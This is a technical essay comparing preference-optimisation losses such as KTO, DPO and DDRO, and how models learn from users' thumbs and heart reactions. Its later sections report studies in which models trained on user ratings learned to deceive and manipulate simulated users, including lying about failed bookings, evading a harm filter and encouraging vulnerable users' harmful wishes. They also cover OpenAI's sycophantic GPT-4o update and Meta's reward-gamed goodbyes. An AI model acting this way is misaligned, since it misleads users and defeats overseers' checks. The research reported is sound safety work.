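KTO puts all the probability on the answer the majority prefers, and at $\beta=0.1$ BCO and DPO put nearly all of it there. DDRO, and DPO at $\beta=1$, leave tea with 73% of the probability, although only 40% of people prefer it. That share depends more on the reference model's original probabilities than on people's preferences.

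The results differ because a 60% majority can mean several things. Under the Bradley-Terry model, everyone has the same rewards and chooses with some randomness, so 60% means coffee is slightly better. DDRO treats 60% as an approval rate that determines how common the answer should become. KTO with equal weights treats the other 40% exactly as it would treat mistakes. The model should always suggest coffee if those people pressed the wrong button, but not if they like tea. The labels are identical in both cases, so no loss computed from them can distinguish the two.

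### What KTO guarantees to a majority

Ethayarajh and colleagues generalise this comparison in Theorem 4.3. A share $p$ of people, more than half, prefers $a$ to $b$, and the rest prefer $b$. If

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)<(1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b),$$

the optimal DPO policy produces $b$ more often than $a$. In the drinks example this happens when $\beta$ is above 0.29. At $\beta=0.1$ it would happen only if the reference model suggested coffee less than 1.7% of the time, which makes tea about 58 times as probable. Between two long texts, a ratio of 58 is small. But people disagree about opinions more than about exact texts, and a model can express one opinion in many wordings, so the condition for two particular texts says little about how often each opinion appears.

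With equal weights, by contrast, the optimal KTO policy doesn't always give only the majority's answer, although they claim that it "will strictly produce" that answer. The proof assumes that the policy can set each answer's distance from the reference point separately, but the reference point is the KL divergence, which changes with the policy. If we recalculate it for each policy in the drinks example with $\beta=1$, a model that suggests coffee 88% of the time has a lower loss per comparison (0.890) than one that always suggests it (0.900). Training would still go past 88%, because KTO holds the reference point constant when it computes the gradient. At $\beta=0.1$, the recalculated loss keeps falling until the model always suggests coffee.

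Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes than DPO when feedback is contradictory. This is true if the worst outcome is a model that mostly gives the minority's answer. A developer who set a large $\beta$ because the reference model is trustworthy might see DPO's result as what the penalty is meant to produce, since a 60% majority is weak evidence against the reference model's strong preference.

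### How unequal weights move the bar

Theorem 4.3 assumes equal weights, but its proof also includes the general loss, which shows what happens when they differ. If a share $q$ of an answer's labels is good, KTO pushes the answer up in proportion to

$$q\,\lambda_D-(1-q)\,\lambda_U.$$

The push is upward when $q$ exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. The weights therefore set a bar for approval, which is one half when they are equal. The table shows the drinks example with $\lambda_U=1$ and $\beta=0.1$:

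| $\lambda_D$ | Approval bar | Push on coffee | Push on tea | Coffee's probability tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.1 | −0.4 | depends on other answers |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 0.67 |

With $\lambda_D=0.5$, the loss pushes the probabilities of both drinks down, and a real model would shift probability to answers nobody rated. With $\lambda_D=2$, it pushes both up. Because the drinks share a fixed total probability, the pushes balance when coffee is about four times as likely as tea. As $\lambda_D$ grows further, coffee's probability approaches 0.6, which is what a model would learn by imitating the preferred answers.

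The majority's answer gets all the probability only when the bar lies between the two approval rates. For equal numbers of good and bad labels, the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend puts the bar between 0.4 and 0.5, so a 60–40 split still goes entirely to coffee (except that with the bar at exactly 0.4, tea gets no push at all). With a 51–49 split and $\lambda_D=4/3$, both answers clear the bar, and coffee's probability tends to only 0.57. A setting meant to correct for imbalanced data can therefore determine whether the model keeps giving the minority's answer.

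Thumbs-up data from users can also behave differently from split comparisons. In a comparison between two answers, the shares add up to 100%, so at most one can have majority support. If users rate each answer separately, 90% might approve of coffee and 60% of tea, and equal weights would then push both up.

### Noise, exceptions and minority tastes

KTO's fading gradient (Proposition 4.1 in the KTO paper) protects the model from mistaken labels but can also keep it from learning hard examples that it needs. To reduce this underfitting, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes over the data. An approved answer whose log-ratio is 60 below the reference point gets 1% of the maximum weight with $\beta=0.1$ and 92% with $\beta=0.01$. A mislabelled answer at that distance gets the same weight, so lowering $\beta$ also removes the protection against mistaken labels.

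The hard examples that KTO ignores are those whose labels conflict with the rest of the data. These labels could be errors, rare exceptions to a rule or the tastes of a minority. Every log-ratio starts at zero, so KTO ignores no example at first, however improbable the answer is under the reference model. An approved answer falls far below the reference point only when training on other examples pushes it there.

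Suppose most users dislike answers in dialect and a few enjoy them. Complaints about dialect lower the log-ratios of all such answers, including those with a thumbs-up, so the thumbs-up counts for less on the next pass. Further complaints about those answers also count for less, because an answer's weight depends on its log-ratio and is the same for either label, so the model stays roughly where the majority's labels left it.

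### The same votes for good drinks and bad ones

Preferences don't reveal how much people value an answer, as the earlier example of raising every reward by 2 showed. Theorem 4.2 formalises that argument, and its proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards change. If people come to expect better drinks as the drinks improve, the values needn't change.

Binary labels can record the absolute level of reward, which neither preferences nor KTO's value function captures. In the drinks example, DPO determines only that coffee's reward is 0.405 higher than tea's, so the rewards could be 3.405 and 3, or −2.595 and −3. With $\beta=1$ and a reference point of zero, the values of coffee and tea are 0.97 and 0.95 in the first case and 0.07 and 0.05 in the second. If people approved with probabilities equal to these values, they would give a thumbs-up almost every time in the first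 case and almost never in the second. KTO would raise the probability of both answers in the first case and lower both in the second, shifting probability to something nobody had rated, such as water. DPO would treat both cases the same. The theorem therefore supports collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels more than it supports using a particular curve to learn from them.

### A second way to say coffee

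For rankings, the Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on the rest of the list. This assumption, called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, fails when two answers are nearly the same.

Suppose the list contains two wordings of the coffee suggestion and one tea suggestion. Coffee drinkers rank both coffee answers above tea, in random order, and tea drinkers rank tea first. Each coffee answer then gets 30% of the first choices, and tea gets 40%.

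No set of rewards fits both the pairwise preferences and the first choices. If we fit the pairwise preferences, each coffee answer has odds of 1.5 to 1 of beating tea, and the model predicts that tea comes first 1/(1.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 25% of the time, although 40% of people put it first. If we fit the first choices, each coffee answer has odds of 0.3 to 0.4 of beating tea, and the model predicts that coffee beats tea in only 43% of pairs, although 60% of people prefer coffee.

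The trained policy depends on which parts of the ranking the loss uses. Suppose the reference model splits its probability of 0.2 equally between the two coffee answers. Minimising each loss gives these results:

| Training data | Estimated chance that coffee beats tea | Probability of either coffee answer, $\beta=1$ | Probability of either coffee answer, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 0.600 | 0.273 | 0.935 |
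| Full ranking | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.996 |
| Best answer only | 0.429 | 0.158 | 0.014 |

When the loss uses only the best answer, the duplicate splits the coffee vote, and at $\beta=0.1$ the model almost stops suggesting coffee, the more popular drink. Using the full ranking favours coffee too much, because the loss treats each coffee drinker's ranking as two successive choices of coffee over tea, but each tea drinker's ranking as only one choice of tea over coffee. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the right result here.

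Near-duplicates are common because developers often draw all the answers on a list from the same model. Removing them before the rating avoids the problem. Training on pairs also helps. It is slightly less statistically efficient when the Plackett-Luce model is correct, but it does much less damage in this example, where that model is wrong.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues ask whether a model could reproduce the split of opinion by suggesting coffee 60% of the time. They argue that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can't do this reliably, even with a reward model that represents people perfectly. In their example, 51% of labellers prefer one of two answers, and a policy that maximises reward with no penalty always gives that answer. They call the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards a minority, *preference collapse*.

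The usual KL penalty prevents total collapse but introduces the reference model's bias. DPO has the same optimum, so the drinks example shows both effects. As $\beta$ shrinks, coffee's probability approaches 1, and as $\beta$ grows, it returns to the reference model's 0.2. A $\beta$ of 0.226 would give 0.6, but if the reference model had been evenly split, $\beta$ would have to be 1, so no single $\beta$ suits every prompt. Stopping training early has the same problem, because different prompts would reach the right split at different times.

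Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the policy matches people's preferences. The policy maximises the average of $r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and the solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. For coffee and tea, that is 0.6 and 0.4, whatever probabilities the reference model gave them. They prove that, apart from added terms that don't affect the solution, only this bonus produces that match. They intend it only for prompts without a single correct answer, because a model that matched people on arithmetic would get a sum wrong 40% of the time if 40% of people did.

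The method failed when applied directly to the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, which reached a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, and natural text should score low.) Without the reference model, nothing keeps the policy from producing any of the enormous number of meaningless texts, on which the reward model is unreliable. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to texts that resemble natural language and penalise the rest heavily. This reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT and from 2.23 to 1.57 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

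Those figures show that the method does what its formula was designed to do, but they measure agreement with a reward model, and no person judged whether the range of answers reflected public opinion. The formula also has the problem of near-duplicates. With two coffee answers and one tea answer, it gives coffee 75% instead of 60%. Since a model can phrase any opinion in many ways, matching preferences over texts can give extra weight to opinions with more wordings.

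### Does the preferred answer gain at all?

The optimal policies above assume that training can set each answer's probability freely. In a language model, all answers share the same parameters, so a training step that favours one answer can make it less probable. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. After a training step, the preferred answer's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, as did the rejected answer's. The base models behaved somewhat better than the instruction-tuned ones, though not consistently.

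Bareilles and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for DPO and many related losses. If training has reached a well-defined minimum and we add one more comparison with a very small weight, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores grows or stays the same. The preferred answer's own score is certain to rise only if a further condition holds. They consider this highly unlikely for language models because the condition involves every possible answer. When each answer has its own parameter, the preferred answer's score always rises.

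DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected answer less probable because they share parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of the log-probabilities are (2, 1) for the preferred answer and (3, 0) for the rejected one. DPO moves the parameters along the difference, (−1, 1). Per unit of step size, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1 and the rejected answer's by 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −3. The gap grows by 2, as intended, but both log-probabilities fall.

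The theorems don't cover KTO, but the same arithmetic applies. A thumbs-up by itself always raises the log-probability of its answer if the step is small enough. In this example it raises it by 5, and a thumbs-down on the similar answer lowers the approved answer's log-probability by 6. At the start of training, with equal weights, the two labels together have the same effect as the DPO step, and the approved answer loses probability. Raising the weight on good labels to $\lambda_D=4/3$ moves both answers in the right direction here, since the approved answer gains 0.67 and the bad one loses 1. KTO with one label per prompt can have the same problem, because bad answers to other prompts can resemble the good one.

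With DDRO and RDRO, an answer that most people approve of can lose probability by design. If 60% of people approve of coffee and 80% approve of tea, coffee's target probability falls from 0.2 to 0.158, because its approval rate is below the average for the prompt.

### Is majority rule fair?

Ethayarajh and colleagues, who developed KTO, also raise the main ethical objection to it. With equal weights, KTO resolves contradictory feedback in favour of the majority. They say this conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. They add that the public datasets come from unrepresentative groups, so the majority in the data may be a minority of the people who use the model.

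The majority's answer is still the best single policy if people are satisfied only when they get the drink they prefer and everyone's satisfaction counts equally. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 60% of people. A model that matches the split of opinion, suggesting coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and an even split satisfies 50%. DPO with $\beta=1$, which mostly suggests tea, satisfies 45%.

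On Rawls's view the even split is better, because each group gets its drink half the time, whereas tea drinkers never get theirs if the model always suggests coffee. The objection is stronger when the minority has more at stake. If the majority mildly prefers a joke that the minority finds degrading, thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, comparisons and rankings all fail to record how much more strongly the minority feels.

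Ethayarajh and colleagues call for losses that resolve contradictions in other ways. They also suggest using cheap binary feedback to reach under-represented groups and to serve different models to different users. In the drinks example, separate models would avoid the compromise, since coffee drinkers and tea drinkers could each get what they want. This approach requires a record of who gave each label, or at least of their group, and none of the losses compared here uses that information.

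## What does a model learn from its own users' thumbs?

Every loss for binary labels treats a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. When the labels come from a chatbot's own users, a click also depends on who chooses to react and on whether a pleasing answer actually helped them. Repeated training on such clicks has taught models to deceive simulated users, and a reward based on real users' thumbs ratings probably helped make a version of ChatGPT flatter people.

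### Who clicks, and when

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies heart reactions to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Users leave a heart by pressing and holding a message, and only about 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users often leave one to end a conversation warmly, so a heart can be more of a goodbye than a judgement of the answer.

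The clicks carry some information about whether users will return. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Han and colleagues controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but enthusiastic people may be more likely both to click and to return.

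A popular answer can get more thumbs-down than thumbs-up if dissatisfied readers click more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 90% of readers like an answer, but satisfied readers click only 0.1% of the time and dissatisfied ones 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 readers, 90 give a thumbs-up and 100 a thumbs-down, so only 47% of the labels are good. KTO with equal weights would then make the answer less probable. Raising the weight on good labels to $\lambda_D=4/3$ lowers the share of good labels needed to make an answer more probable from 50% to 43%, which fixes this case. But no single pair of weights works if click rates differ between tasks, for example if people often click thumbs-up on a comforting message but rarely on a correct tax calculation.

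A missing reaction is even harder to interpret. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 of them with a heart, and counted every message without a heart as a negative example. At a rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, 100,000 hearts would come from about 100 million messages, and most of those without a heart were presumably fine.

### Reactions in the next message

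Users also react in words. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. The model labelled 82% of them as containing no explicit feedback, 17% as containing a complaint and 1% as containing praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Much of the difference in feedback rates probably comes from how feedback is defined, because Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a request for more information as negative feedback. Praise was rare in both studies.

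When users complain about an answer, they often ask for something the original prompt didn't mention, such as a label on the y-axis of a plot. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare answers that had drawn complaints with the chatbot's next attempt. The reward model preferred the second attempt 58% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it didn't. Losses for binary labels use only the prompt, the answer and the label, so treating the complaint as a negative label would lower the probability of an answer that may have been reasonable given the prompt.

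Liu and colleagues tried to recover this lost information by having a stronger model rewrite each answer to address the complaint, then training on the rewritten answers. This helped on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but not on WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more complex.

Praise can be misleading too. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Users also complain about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 reactions, which they used to train a reward model with 4 billion parameters. In tests on dangerous requests, the reward model scored the refusal higher in 90.4% of cases, compared with 28.5% without the correction.

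Such a small share of the data (0.3%) probably mattered so much partly because refusals are rare. They made up under 1% of WildChat responses in Liu and colleagues' sample, so the 572 may have been a large share of all the refusals in the dataset. The correction also had a drawback that Peng and colleagues don't discuss. On harmless requests, the reward model's preference for the helpful answer over a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

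Despite the noise, user reactions can train a useful reward model. The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as conventional reward models trained on annotators' pairs, though it was weaker on some benchmarks and stronger on others. For the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many people gave a better reward model. Peng and colleagues then used their reward model to choose pairs for DPO during training, and reported improvements in mathematics, instruction following and creative writing.

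### Approval and benefit

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. In all three categories, users rated the flagged conversations thumbs-up more often than average.

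Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice, for instance by sending a message it wrote, and many who had done so expressed regret. Users can therefore give a thumbs-down for harm they have noticed, but those who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain.

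These results are correlations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who ask for a firm verdict on their partner may be pleased to get one for reasons unrelated to its effect on them. The flagged conversations also made up less than 10% of rated interactions throughout the period. But if users could recognise these risks and disliked them, approval should have been lower.

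### Repeated KTO on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on such ratings. They started with the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated the conversations as those users would. The researchers kept a small share of conversations with the highest ratings as good examples and a small share with the lowest as bad ones, then ran KTO on them for one pass. They used the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, but their learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ was four times the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

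There were four settings, with a total of 128,000 opening situations:

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and omit its dangers |
| Booking a trip | Apparent success, because they couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of travelling |
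| Advice about a first harmful step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To play down the risks so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because KTO can reinforce only answers the model already produces by chance, and the most rewarded answers conflicted with the model's safety training. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviour with less tuning of the settings.

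Realistically, not every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did and the rest rewarded sound advice. The prompt included a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage this group's harmful wishes and to behave properly with everyone else. It still did so when the profiles didn't mention gullibility.

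KTO's tendency to follow the majority preference does not prevent this, because the profiles let the model treat the two groups' prompts as different. The selection of examples may also have contributed. If vulnerable users give unusually high or low ratings, their conversations make up more than 2% of those kept for training.

### Which countermeasures helped?

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, which they made by splitting public preference pairs into good and bad examples. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have been falsely reassured.

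The benchmarks were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Scores often did not change even when every simulated user had rewarded harm, and when 2% had, they were indistinguishable from the original model's. A benchmark will not elicit the behaviour if it lacks the user profiles that trigger it.

Filtering the training conversations worked better. Before each round of training, GPT-4o mini removed those in which it judged that the model had behaved harmfully. Williams and colleagues tried filters based on a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples for KTO. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was best in every case, and combining their advantages didn't help.

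In the booking setting, filtering made the problem harder to detect. The filter caught open lies, so the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to discourage the user from booking at all, for example by questioning the weather at the destination, which the filter missed. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the obvious harm from the training data, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

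### Is KTO the cause?

Williams and colleagues attribute the manipulation to imperfect feedback. If manipulation earns high ratings, any method that makes highly rated answers more likely will reinforce it, and they expect stronger methods to reinforce it more effectively. In preliminary experiments, they replaced KTO with a version of expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate only the highest-rated conversations. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable.

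Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model manipulates a certain kind of user 1% of the time, and these users approve 90% of manipulative answers and 30% of honest ones. Imitating the approved answers triples the odds of manipulation, even without a value function or bad examples. If each round starts from the model the previous round produced, the share of manipulative answers reaches 45% after four rounds and 71% after five.

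The loss may still affect how quickly the behaviour develops and how far it goes. We could test this by training models with KTO, BCO, RDRO and GRPO on identical simulated users and comparing them when each has moved equally far from its starting point. A second test would keep KTO and change only the feedback, so that users rate the booking after they arrive at the airport. If Williams and colleagues are right, manipulation should appear with every loss in the first test and largely disappear in the second.

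The simulated users are the main weakness of the experiments. Williams and colleagues decided what these users would reward, so the results show what a model learns if people give such feedback, but not how many people do. They acknowledge that the setup for advice about harmful steps is unrealistic. The simulated users also rated every conversation, whereas Meta's users react to about one message in a thousand. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, because training on longer ones was unstable. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and, in a setting such as drug use, unethical. A safer version could test booking errors on volunteers who learn the truth at the end.

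### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

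OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, not KTO, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Other changes concerned the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

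A new reward can have this effect long before it outweighs the old one. Suppose an honest and a flattering answer are equally probable under the reference model. The primary reward favours the honest one by 0.3, the thumbs reward favours the flattering one by 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the two weights adding up to one, the optimal policy changes as follows:

| Weight on the thumbs reward | Probability of the flattering answer |
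|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 55% |

The combined reward still favours honesty at a weight of 0.3, but the model already flatters about a third of the time.

OpenAI's criteria for releasing the update didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, but the users' approval couldn't reveal that the model was too eager to please them.

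OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

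### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Han and colleagues did publish such a comparison. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight on a third reward, the predicted chance of a heart. As at OpenAI, this was reinforcement learning with several rewards. They then assigned Meta AI's users to the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each:

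| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. If such messages were still twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would explain only about two points of the 28% rise, and the warmer tone probably accounts for much more.

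Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that the method maintains helpfulness and safety, but their measurements show that both declined. The smaller gain in hearts is less certain than its $p$-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The 28% gain is large enough that this problem doesn't put it in doubt. It amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, and it doesn't show whether the people who left no heart were better off.

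Across ten earlier models, none of them trained on the prediction, the predicted number of hearts had closely tracked the real number (a correlation of 0.95). A model trained on the prediction can learn to give answers that score well for the wrong reason, such as the goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

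### Learning what one person prefers

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, train a small add-on to the model for each user instead of training one model on everyone's reactions. Their method, C-BPO, uses the user's own texts as good examples and other users' texts as bad ones, so it doesn't require anyone to click a thumb.

Those labels are partly wrong, because people have much in common. Another researcher's abstract is also clear and grammatical, and the model shouldn't learn to avoid that. Ma and colleagues assume that a share $\alpha$ of the other users' texts matches the target user's preferences, and subtract the expected contribution of that share from the loss on bad examples. With $r$ for the implied reward and $\delta$ for a reference point like BCO's, the loss is

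$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[-\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big]+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}\big[-\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[-\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big]\Big).$$

At the start of training, when every implied reward is zero, the correction only multiplies BCO's gradient by $1/(1-\alpha)$. Its main effect comes later, as the user's own texts gain probability. The subtracted term then grows until the second part of the loss reaches zero, and C-BPO stops lowering the probability of other people's texts. This happens sooner when the users have more in common. If $\alpha=0.4$ and the two groups of texts move equally far from the reference point, it happens when each is 0.64 away, whereas BCO would keep moving them apart.

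Ma and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ from numerical representations of the users' texts. They tested the method with Mistral 7B on five writing tasks, using ROUGE-1 to measure how many words the output shared with the user's own text (1 is a perfect match). CoPE, a rival method, generates worse answers for each prompt and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

| Task | Imitating the user's texts | KTO | BCO | CoPE | C-BPO |
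|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than plain imitation on every task, so treating other people's writing as simply bad was harmful. With the correction, the same texts became useful. KTO and BCO also got worse when the other users were chosen because they were similar to the target user, while C-BPO improved most when the other users were very different. Both results fit the explanation that shared preferences were the problem.

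Word overlap with a person's past writing is a narrow measure of a good personal assistant, and Ma and colleagues didn't test conversations. The method needs access to other users' raw texts, which is a privacy risk and rules out training that keeps each person's data on their own device. The model learns from what people wrote, so its training doesn't directly reward flattery. It would if a developer replaced those texts with answers that the user had given a thumbs-up, and Williams and colleagues expect separate models for each user to make manipulation worse.
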